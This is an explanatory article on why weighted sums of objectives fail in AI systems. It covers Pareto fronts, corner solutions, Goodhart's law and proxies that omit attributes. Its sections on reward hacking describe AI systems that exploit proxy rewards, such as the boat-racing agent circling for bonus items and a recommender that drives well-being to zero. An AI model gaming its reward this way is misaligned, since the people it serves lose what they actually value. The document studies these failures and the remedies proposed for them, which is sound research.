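# How weighted sums of objectives fail in AI systems, and the constraints and aspirations proposed instead

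## Objectives, weights and proxies

An AI system usually has to do well at several things at once. A chatbot's answers should be correct, short and safe to act on. A dam controller should generate electricity without flooding the farms downstream. Designers mostly score each objective separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight, add up the results, and build the system to maximise the total. This total is a weighted sum, and the method is called linear scalarisation. It is easy to use and often harmless, but it lets a large enough gain on one score make up for any loss on another. Researchers have therefore proposed alternatives. Some use constraints, which are conditions that must hold regardless of gains elsewhere. Others use aspirations, which specify the range of results that is good enough.

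### One assistant, three scores

Take an assistant that answers questions from the public. Its developers care about correctness, brevity and safety. Each of these is an *objective*, a quantity the designer cares about. Suppose the developers have four versions of the assistant and give each an average score from 0 to 10 on every objective (these are made-up numbers):

| Version | Correctness | Brevity | Safety |
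|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Concise | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Vague | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Blunt | 8 | 9 | 2 |

Blunt gives quick, mostly accurate answers but leaves out warnings. For example, it will tell someone the usual dose of a painkiller without mentioning the maximum.

Each version follows a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its actions or answers. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) treats a policy as a mapping from each situation to the probability of each available action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the response (Song, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

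The *feasible set* contains all combinations of objective values that the system can achieve. Here it has four members, one for each row. For a real model it is too big to list, and developers only learn about the parts they try.

Nobody should choose Vague, because Concise beats it on all three objectives. The other three are harder to rank, since each beats each of the others on at least one objective. They make up the *Pareto front*, the feasible combinations in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Hayes and colleagues formally define the front as the set of policies that no other policy dominates, where one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy can be on the front and still score poorly on an objective, as Blunt does with a 2 for safety.

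### From a list to one number

A single score shows which of any two policies is better, or that they tie, but a list of scores gives what Hayes and colleagues call a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs unranked. For example, Thorough is better than Concise on correctness but worse on brevity, and those scores alone don't determine which is better overall.

That is awkward for standard optimisers, because they need a single ranking. A training algorithm changes a model a little at a time in whatever direction raises its score. If a change makes answers more correct and less safe, the algorithm needs some rule for whether to count it as progress. The weighted sum supplies one:

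R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wK rK

Here K is the number of objectives, r1 to rK are their scores, and w1 to wK are their weights, which are usually positive and add up to 1. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that once the designer has fixed the weights, the problem has only one objective, R, and the usual methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can solve it. This is much of the reason weighted sums are popular.

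The choice of weights matters a good deal. Suppose the developers keep the weight on correctness at 0.5 and move the rest from safety to brevity, a tenth at a time:

| Weights (correctness, brevity, safety) | Thorough | Concise | Vague | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.8 |

Each row has a different winner.

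The weights fix an *exchange rate* between any two objectives. If objective i falls by one point, objective j has to rise by wi/wj points to keep the sum the same. With the weights in the middle row, two thirds of a point of brevity makes up for one point of safety. Moving from Concise to Blunt loses six points of safety, which takes 1.2 off the total, and gains one point of correctness and two of brevity, which add 0.5 and 0.6. The total drops by 0.1, so Concise stays ahead. With the weights in the bottom row, the same move takes off only 0.6 and adds 1.3, so Blunt overtakes Concise.

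A weighted sum trades one objective against another at the same rate at every level. A drop from 9 to 8 on safety lowers the total by as much as a drop from 2 to 1. Every sum with positive weights therefore allows an *unbounded tradeoff*, in which a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. The feasible set, meaning the options available, determines whether a strong optimiser ends up at an extreme solution that puts everything into one objective.

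Designers mostly choose the weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineers put a large penalty on floods, a reward on power output and a smaller penalty on every period in which farmers are short of water. They run the optimiser, look at the resulting policy, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineers see only the policies that their particular guesses produce. Doubling the reward for power also may not double the power. The procedure also leaves engineers to settle questions about floods and harvests that a government should decide.

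The single number also hides the reasons for a choice. In another of their examples, a robot smashes a vase. Someone who asks why it didn't swerve learns that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. With separate scores, they might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. They could then dispute the estimate or say they would happily have taken the risk.

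### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The scores so far have been exactly right, but real scores seldom are. Brevity is easy to score because a program can count words. Correctness needs a grader, who may miss a mistake that is stated confidently, and safety needs someone to imagine what a reader might do with the answer. The *true utility* is how much the designer actually values each outcome. The system has no access to it, so it optimises a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the true utility. Song describes the true utility in language model training as an "oracle" reward that reflects human preferences. Developers can't access this reward directly either, so in one common method they collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to approximate it.

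A proxy can differ from the true utility because one of its scores is wrong or missing. It can also differ in form, because what the designer values may not be a weighted sum. For example, the assistant's developers may feel that a safety score of 2 rules a version out, however good its other scores are.

The standard warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart discussed the new practice of steering an economy by money supply targets. He suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. He has called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The best-known wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When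 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, from which employers learn less about a student the more everyone expects to get one.

The law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, so that a basketball team which picks players by height alone (the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019)) gets tall players who are not the best ones.
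- In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge reads too low in a storm stronger than its makers designed it for.
- In the *causal* variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal: informative answers tend to be long, but training a model towards length, to use an illustration from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), produces longer answers that are no better.
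- In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The regressional variant is the mildest of these and the one no designer can avoid, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the variants often occur together.

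El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how likely very large errors are. Damage is more likely when the tail is long. A proxy that is nearly right on ordinary cases may therefore still be dangerous to maximise if it is wildly wrong on a few unusual ones.

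### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning the usual name for this kind of failure is *reward hacking*. A well-known case is the program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonus items, and never followed the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the term a formal basis. They write J1 and J2 for the average total reward that a policy earns under two reward functions, say the proxy and the true one. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

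J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

In words, the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose the true utility of the assistant's developers has the weights in the top row of the second table, but they train on those in the bottom row by mistake. Training that moves the assistant from Concise to Blunt looks like an improvement because it raises the proxy from 7.1 to 7.8, but it lowers the true utility from 7.3 to 6.4.

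A proxy can leave something out and still be safe by this test. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, ranking the combinations by reward never reverses the owner's preference between any two. If it earns a reward only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rather have those two clean.

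This safety holds only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is no longer safe. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen, never the attic, and the bedroom nine times in ten. It earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it is worth more to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy can avoid being hackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance. When the set of policies is finite, there are always less trivial pairs of proxy and true reward that avoid hacking.

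By that standard nearly every practical proxy is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts disagreements in both directions, including behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but does enormous good. Training a robot to wash dishes will not produce behaviour of that kind, such as solving climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because training may never come near the policies on which the proxy and true rewards disagree.

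Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), therefore define reward hacking differently. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, for instance the model before further training. Reward hacking has occurred if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is closer to the usual complaint that optimisation left people worse off than before. The definition of Skalse and colleagues is better suited to asking whether that could happen at all.

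### Wrong shape, wrong measure, failed training

Suppose the finished assistant behaves like Blunt, or worse, and gives answers that are admirably short but sometimes dangerous. People who see this tend to blame the weighted sum, Goodhart's law or the training without distinguishing between them, though they are different faults.

Every score may be accurate and the mistake may be adding them up, because the developers would never have accepted so little safety for any amount of brevity. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, say the sum assumes compensation, meaning that a gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another. On their account, a single number works when the objectives are measurable, comparable on one scale, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. They think a breach of privacy, for example, should not become acceptable because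 the answer was helpful.

A weighted sum can also fail because it omits an objective or measures one badly, even if adding the objectives would have been fine. For example, a safety score might count warnings but miss dangerous advice, or there might be no safety score at all. Goodhart's law covers failures of this kind. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this misspecification, a gap between what the developer intends and the objective the developer writes down.

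Training may also stall when the model has learned only the easiest objective. A model can learn to be brief quickly, since it only has to stop sooner, whereas learning to be correct and careful takes much longer. If progress stalls early, the assistant is brief but has learned little about the other two, even though other policies would score higher on the same weighted sum. Maier and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from misspecification. They argue that a trained model can miss even a perfect objective because it cannot represent the best policy, its training data are limited, or the search stops short. Stalling on the easiest objective is an example of the search stopping short. Designers who combine separate reward signals during training have to watch for it.

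The assistant's answers alone do not show which fault is responsible, and the right repair depends on the fault. A better optimiser helps an assistant whose training stalled, but it can make the assistant worse if the weighted sum has the wrong form or includes a bad measure.

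## How a weighted sum leads to extreme solutions

A weighted sum trades one objective for another at a fixed rate, however little of either is left. With weights of 1.1 on objective A and 1 on objective B, a gain of about 0.91 on A makes up for a loss of 1 on B, and a gain of about 909 makes up for a loss of 1,000. Whether an optimiser makes such a trade depends on the options available to it.

### Perfect substitutes

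Economists call goods perfect substitutes if a buyer will exchange them at a constant rate. *Consumer Choice*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, gives the example of someone who likes Coke and Pepsi equally well. If Coke costs $1 and Pepsi $1.50, this person buys only Coke. All Coke, all Pepsi and any combination are equally good only when the prices are equal.

In the chapter, such a buyer's utility is the weighted sum U = αA + βB. With income I and prices PA and PB, spending everything on A gives a utility of αI/PA, and spending everything on B gives βI/PB. The buyer only has to compare these two numbers, because any mixture gives a utility in between. If Pepsi stays at $1.50 and Coke goes from $1.49 to $1.51, the whole order switches from Coke to Pepsi. Economists call this kind of extreme solution a corner solution.

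In most shopping, each extra unit of a good adds less benefit than the last. In another of the chapter's examples, a diner at a pizza parlour chooses between slices of pizza and bowls of salad. After enough pizza, the next dollar does more good spent on salad, so the diner ends up with some of each. This switch never happens with perfect substitutes, because if Coke is the better buy for the first can, it is still the better buy for the hundredth.

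The outcome therefore depends on two rates. The first, set by the weights, is how much of one objective makes up for losing a unit of the other. The second, set by the available options, is how much of one objective the system can get by giving up a unit of the other. For a shopper, this is the ratio of the prices. If both rates are constant and differ even slightly, the system moves everything it can into one objective. With more than two objectives, everything goes to the one that adds most to the weighted sum per unit of effort or money.

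Sometimes an extreme solution is the right one. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that linear utility fits cases where each objective is a resource that people can buy or sell on an open market. A farm that grows only wheat can sell some of it to buy barley, so growing no barley is not a disaster. But people can't buy back most of what they care about.

### Ten units to divide

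Suppose a system has ten units to divide between A and B, so that A + B = 10. The designer's true utility is

U = −(e^−A + e^−B)

where e is about 2.718. The term for each objective is almost nothing when there is plenty of it and grows very fast when it runs short. For B it is 0.007 at B = 5, 1 at B = 0 and 148 at B = −5.

The best division is (5, 5). Moving one unit from B to A, to get (6, 4), costs 0.0116 on B and saves only 0.0043 on A. Right at (5, 5), a little more A is worth as much as a little more B, so a designer who asked what the weights should be near that point would arrive at equal weights. Suppose the designer gets one of them wrong by a tenth and builds the system to maximise this proxy:

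P = 1.1A + B

Because B is always 10 − A, the proxy simplifies to P = 10 + 0.1A. Each unit moved from B to A raises P by 0.1, no matter how many have already been moved.

| Division (A, B) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10.5 | −0.013 |
| (10, 0) | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| (15, −5) | 11.5 | −148 |
| (20, −10) | 12.0 | −22,026 |

Each step down the table adds half a point to the proxy, but the first step makes the true utility about 74 times worse, and each of the next two makes it about 148 times worse than in the row above.

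How far this goes depends on whether B has a lower limit. If A and B are hours of work on two tasks, B can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at (10, 0). If they are the balances of two bank accounts, the system can keep moving money out of B until it reaches the overdraft limit. With no such limit, the proxy has no maximum, and an error of a tenth in one weight leads to an unlimited loss.

A smaller error leads to the same extreme solution. With a weight of 1.001 on A, each unit moved adds 0.001 instead of 0.1. A weak optimiser might stop early because the gains are so small, but a strong one would still move every unit. Leaving B out of the proxy has the same effect, with a bigger gain at each step.

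Correct weights don't solve the problem either. With equal weights, the proxy is 10 at every point on the line, including (20, −10), so maximising it doesn't favour (5, 5) over any other point. The designer's utility has a best division because the value of another unit depends on how much there is already, and no pair of fixed weights can represent that dependence.

### A curved front

In the ten-unit example, each additional unit of A always reduces B by one unit. Often, though, each additional unit of A reduces B by more than the previous one did. Suppose the system can reach any combination of nonnegative A and B that satisfies A² + B² ≤ 100. The Pareto front is then a quarter circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10) that bulges away from the origin.

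The same faulty weights, 1.1 and 1, now select about (7.4, 6.7). The true utility there is −0.0018, only slightly below this curve's maximum of −0.0017 at about (7.07, 7.07).

The optimiser stops because each further increase in A requires giving up more B. At a point (A, B) on the circle, a small increase in A reduces B by about A/B times as much. This ratio is 0.58 at (5, 8.7) and about 2.1 at (9, 4.4). With these weights, increasing A raises the weighted sum only while it loses less than 1.1 units of B per unit of A, so the optimum is where A/B = 1.1. Together with A² + B² = 100, this gives B = 10/√(1.1² + 1), or about 6.73, and A is about 7.40.

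Other weights show how much the shape matters. In this table the weight on B is always 1, and B can't go below zero on the straight front:

| Weight on A | Optimum on the straight front | Optimum on the curved front |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0, 10) | (6.7, 7.4) |
| 1 | every point ties | (7.1, 7.1) |
| 1.1 | (10, 0) | (7.4, 6.7) |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (8.9, 4.5) |
| 10 | (10, 0) | (9.95, 1.0) |

Raising the weight on A from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the system from one end of the straight front to the other, while on the curved front each objective changes by less than a unit. But the curve protects only against small errors in the weight. With a weight of 10 on A, B falls to about 1 and the true utility is −0.37, more than 200 times worse than at the best point on the curve.

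Even that weight doesn't take the system all the way to (10, 0), and no positive weights would. The lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explain this with the idea of a bounded trade-off. With two objectives, a point on the front has a bounded trade-off if there is some fixed number M such that no move away from it gains more than M units of one objective per unit lost on the other. The corner (10, 0) fails this test. Giving up 0.005 of A there buys about 0.32 of B, or 63 units for one, and for smaller moves the ratio grows without limit. However small the weight on B, some move off the corner is still worth making. The notes state a theorem that on a front curved like this one, every point with a bounded trade-off is an optimum for some set of positive weights. (The similar phrase *unbounded tradeoff* describes the designer's formula, whereas a bounded trade-off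 is a property of the options.)

On a curved front, the designer can in principle get any compromise with a bounded trade-off by adjusting the weights, but the right weights may be hard to find. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain why evenly spaced weights fail to give evenly spaced results even on fronts with a favourable shape. The weights correspond to the slope of the front, and equal steps in the weights are not equal steps along it. On the quarter circle, with weights that add up to 1, raising the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the optimum about 2 units along the front, from (7.1, 7.1) to (8.3, 5.5), while raising it from 0.9 to 1 moves it only about 1.1 units. On other curves the differences can be much larger, so a designer who tries ten evenly spaced weightings may see eight nearly identical policies and miss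 most of the front.

### A compromise that no weights select

Weighted sums do have one useful guarantee, which is that any optimum is on the Pareto front if all the weights are positive. Otherwise, some other feasible point would be at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher. A designer who maximises such a sum therefore never ends up with something like the Vague assistant, which Concise beat on every score. With a weight of zero on B, however, the points (10, 0) and (10, 5) tie, and the optimiser might return the worse one.

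The reverse isn't true, because a point can be on the front without being the optimum for any weights. Suppose a system has only three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on A and B. No policy dominates another, so all three are on the front. If the weight on A is w and the weight on B is 1 − w, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the one-sided policies always scores at least 5, and the balanced policy is never the optimum. Under the true utility from the ten-unit example, the balanced policy is much better, scoring −0.037 against −1.0 for each of the others.

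A graph of the policies, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, shows why. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The optimum is the last policy this line touches as it moves outward. The line through the two one-sided policies passes through (5, 5), so the balanced policy at (4, 4) lies below it. With any other slope, the last policy the line touches is one of the one-sided policies. If the balanced policy had scored (6, 6), it would have been above the line through the other two and had the highest weighted sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

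Das and Dennis give a similar geometrical argument that weighted sums find points on all parts of the front only if the front is convex. Engineers usually minimise objectives rather than maximise them, and they call a front convex if it bulges towards better results, as the quarter circle does here.

If the whole front curves the wrong way, a weighted sum can find only its ends, and sometimes not even those. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* gives the example of someone who wants to enclose a large rectangular plot with a short fence. For a given length of fence, a square encloses the most land, so the Pareto front consists of squares of every size. With a weight of 0.5 on area and 0.5 on keeping the fence short, a square with side x scores 0.5x² − 2x. The score is −2 for a side of 2, 0 for a side of 4, 30 for a side of 10 and 4,800 for a side of 100. It falls until the side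 reaches 2 and then rises without limit, so the sum has no optimum. Other weights move the low point, but the score still rises without limit after it. With equal weights and a limited supply of fencing, the best choice is the largest possible square or, if that would have a side under 4, the smallest possible plot. Someone who wanted a garden of moderate size could not get one by adjusting the weights.

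The Pareto fronts of real design problems can have dents too. In topology optimisation, a program decides where to put material in a structure, often to keep it both light and stiff. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) describes the front in such problems as a series of local segments. Each segment appears to be convex, but the whole front need not be. In the paper's numerical comparisons, the shape of the front strongly affected how well weighted sums covered it. Trying more weights cannot fix poor coverage caused by the front's shape, so the paper recommends evenly spaced weights for convex fronts or for a first look at a new problem.

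An unreachable compromise is a different problem from an extreme solution, though both can leave B at zero. In the ten-unit example, the balanced division loses because the weights are slightly unequal, and it would tie for first place if they were equal. In the three-policy example, it loses with any weights. The unbounded tradeoff is a third problem, which is built into the formula and present even when nothing goes wrong. On the quarter circle, a large enough gain on A would make up for B falling to zero, but no point on the curve has one. Moving from (7.4, 6.7) to (10, 0) adds about 2.9 to the total through A and subtracts 6.7 through B.

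Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, raise both the unbounded tradeoff and the unreachable compromise as objections to training language models on a single number. They call the first an "Archimedean compensatory property", after the mathematical principle that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, will exceed any other amount. On the second, they write that linear scalarisation cannot recover policies in the dents of the front. The two problems need different solutions. If developers found a policy scoring (6, 6), some weights would select it, but the formula would still let enough A outweigh any loss of B.

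### Mixing policies at random

Choosing between policies at random is another way to fill a dent. Suppose the system tosses a coin before each run and follows the (10, 0) policy on heads and the (0, 10) policy on tails. On average it scores (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. A biased coin gives any other point on the straight line between the two policies' scores. Once the system can mix policies, (4, 4) is no longer on the Pareto front for average scores.

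For each choice of weights, a designer can collect one optimal deterministic policy, meaning one that never acts at random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that mixtures of these policies supply the whole Pareto front once random policies are allowed, and credits the idea to 2009 work by Vamplew and colleagues. Hayes and colleagues add that the collection is then sufficient even for a designer whose utility is not a weighted sum, provided that the utility rises with each objective.

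The objection that weighted sums miss the dents therefore holds for a fixed list of policies, but not for a system that may randomise freely, because its achievable average scores have no dents. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses the fact that in a standard decision problem with finitely many situations and actions, these scores form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents that may have more than three dimensions.

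But filling the dent doesn't make the weighted sum choose the middle. The mixtures of (10, 0) and (0, 10) lie on the line A + B = 10, as in the ten-unit example. With equal weights every mixture ties, and with unequal weights the optimiser picks one end. Kubo and colleagues note that, in general, weighted sums tend to pick the corners of the polytope, that a whole face can tie, and that a small change in the weights can make the solution jump. They avoid this by replacing the sum with a curved formula, and prove that each setting of the preferences then gives a single best set of average scores, which changes gradually as the preferences change.

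A policy can also do well on average and badly on every run. Suppose two villages share a water supply, and each day the system can either send all ten units to one village or use a leaky arrangement that gives each village four. If the villages have storage tanks, choosing the recipient by coin toss every morning works reasonably well, because each village averages about five units a day over the months. Without tanks, one village goes dry every day. Under the true utility from the ten-unit example, the average allocation scores −0.013, but each day's actual allocation scores −1.0. The leaky arrangement scores −0.037 every day, so villages without tanks should prefer it. No choice of weights will select it, and the coin toss is not a substitute for these villages.

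Random choices are also hard to defend to the people they affect. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a policy that chooses treatments based on a patient's health. If the policy is random, two patients in the same condition may get different treatments because of a random number generator, and he asks how anyone would explain that to practitioners. A hospital that therefore insists on deterministic policies is again choosing from a fixed list, and a weighted sum may miss the best compromise on that list.

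## Objectives that are left out or measured with error

A curved front protects a designer against a slightly wrong weight, but not against a missing objective. On the quarter circle, forgetting B would give it a weight of zero, so the optimum would be (10, 0) and all of B would be lost. Omissions are hard to avoid because designers tend to leave out whatever they can't measure. The scores they include contain errors, and a strong optimiser tends to pick the options where those errors are largest.

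### A recommender with two missing attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system that changes the world on someone's behalf. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about, and the person's utility rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so once the system has used them up, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person can't specify everything, so the proxy, which is the objective the system is given, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The rest are *unmentioned attributes*. The only assumption about how the system searches is that it stays within the limits and eventually raises the proxy to its highest feasible value.

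Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the sum of the four attributes' squares is capped at 100. The designers optimise only ad revenue and engagement, because ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

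Suppose no attribute can go below zero. The best state has all four attributes at 5, which uses up the limit (4 × 25 = 100) and gives a utility of 20. Maximising only ad revenue plus engagement puts each of those at about 7.07 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a utility of 14.1.

The decline isn't visible at first. Suppose the service starts with a chronological feed that is good for diversity and well-being, and the system then raises ad revenue and engagement together while the other two fall together (the starting values are made up):

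| Ad revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A brief test of the system would show a real improvement. But the last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers the true utility by almost 1.9.

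Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't help, since every pair ends at 14.1. A proxy with three of the four attributes ends at 17.3, still below the original feed's 18.8.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the system settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose well-being were still above its lower bound in that state. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Spending those on ad revenue would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum. The same argument applies to every other unmentioned attribute.

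This argument holds for any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, not just for sums. If the designers replaced A + B with √A + √B, each further unit of ad revenue or engagement would count for less, but diversity and well-being would still end at zero because the proxy would still leave them out.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 doesn't prove that anyone is worse off, because the unmentioned attributes might hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask when an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. Their condition concerns the states that the resources allow, ignoring the lower bounds for now. For every utility level u, the states among these with a utility of at least u must form a *compact* set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either needs more than the available resources or has a utility below u.

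Theorem 2 is that if this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level u or below, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the states with a utility of at least u has the highest proxy value among them. From that state the system can lower an unmentioned attribute a little further, if the lower bound allows, to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with a utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that the system can maximise while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

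The ten-unit example meets the condition because its true utility falls rapidly as either objective runs short. A utility of A + B with the limit A + B ≤ 10 fails it, because the system can move units from B to A forever without changing the utility.

Proposition 1 gives a simpler test based on *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero. The test also requires that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, and that a further unit always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Sensitivity falls when people care less about each extra unit, as with the pizza and salad, or when each extra unit uses more resources, as on the quarter circle.

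Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but the loss of utility in this example is limited. Resource use depends on the square of each attribute, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Even with lower bounds far below zero, the system would leave diversity and well-being at zero, and utility would end at 14.1.

### Fixing the other attributes or changing the proxy

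One remedy in the paper is to stop the system from affecting the unmentioned attributes. The designer can then use the true utility, with those attributes fixed at their present values, as the proxy, and any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This rules out some improvements, however. In the recommender's original feed, ad revenue and engagement are equal and all the resources are in use, so with diversity and well-being fixed, the system can't improve the feed, even though a utility of 20 is available.

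Building a system that leaves alone the many attributes nobody has listed is also hard. Researchers working on *impact minimisation* try to get round this by penalising change in general. In 2017, for example, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the likely states of the world with those expected if the AI had never existed, and penalising large differences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

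Their other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. Regular checks alone don't guarantee an improvement, because between two checks the system might destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in ad revenue. In the worst case, the best choice is therefore to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the system doesn't waste resources, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise one in the proxy. They prove that the person can then guarantee an improvement, at least for small changes, by building the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity.

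In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). In the original feed, the sensitivity is 0.17 for ad revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to start with ad revenue and engagement as the proxy. They should have stopped when all four attributes reached 5. If they checked only after ad revenue and engagement had reached 6.5, they should have switched the proxy to diversity and well-being.

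Combining the two remedies can bring the system to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system holds the others fixed. Starting from the original feed, a first round with ad revenue and diversity brings both to about 5 and raises utility to 19.4. A second round with engagement and well-being raises utility to 20.

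This requires the person to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those too hard to measure. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that measuring sensitivities requires measuring the true utility, and that someone who could measure every attribute would have little reason to use a proxy.

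Neth considers a less demanding strategy called "chill optimization". The designer optimises the best available proxy, stops when things seem to be getting worse overall, and then tries to find a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether the true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard. When ad revenue and engagement go from 5 to 6, the recommender's utility falls from 20 to 19.5. The designers could easily miss this while both numbers on their dashboard are rising. Neth adds that harm may appear late, and that it may be unclear whether the system caused it.

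### Does leaving something out always do harm?

Neth also questions what the theorems establish. A proxy can leave out features, include them all in a simpler form (such as x + y when the true utility is αx + βy), or track something that the designer doesn't value but believes is correlated with what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model omissions, but Neth points out that Theorem 1 also covers the correlated case, because its proof doesn't require the true utility to rise with the attributes in the proxy. If a designer wants x and optimises y, x is an unmentioned attribute and ends at its minimum. The theorem doesn't apply to a proxy like the one in the ten-unit example, which includes both objectives and is wrong only in its form.

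Neth objects to Theorem 2 because compactness doesn't show whether a particular proxy will do harm. Suppose someone's utility is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The compactness condition holds, and maximising happiness alone leads to about (4.25, 0). This lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2), because they gain about 2.25 in happiness and can lose only 2 in beauty. The example counts against reading the theorem as a general guarantee that proxies end in harm. It isn't a counterexample, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a low enough lower bound.

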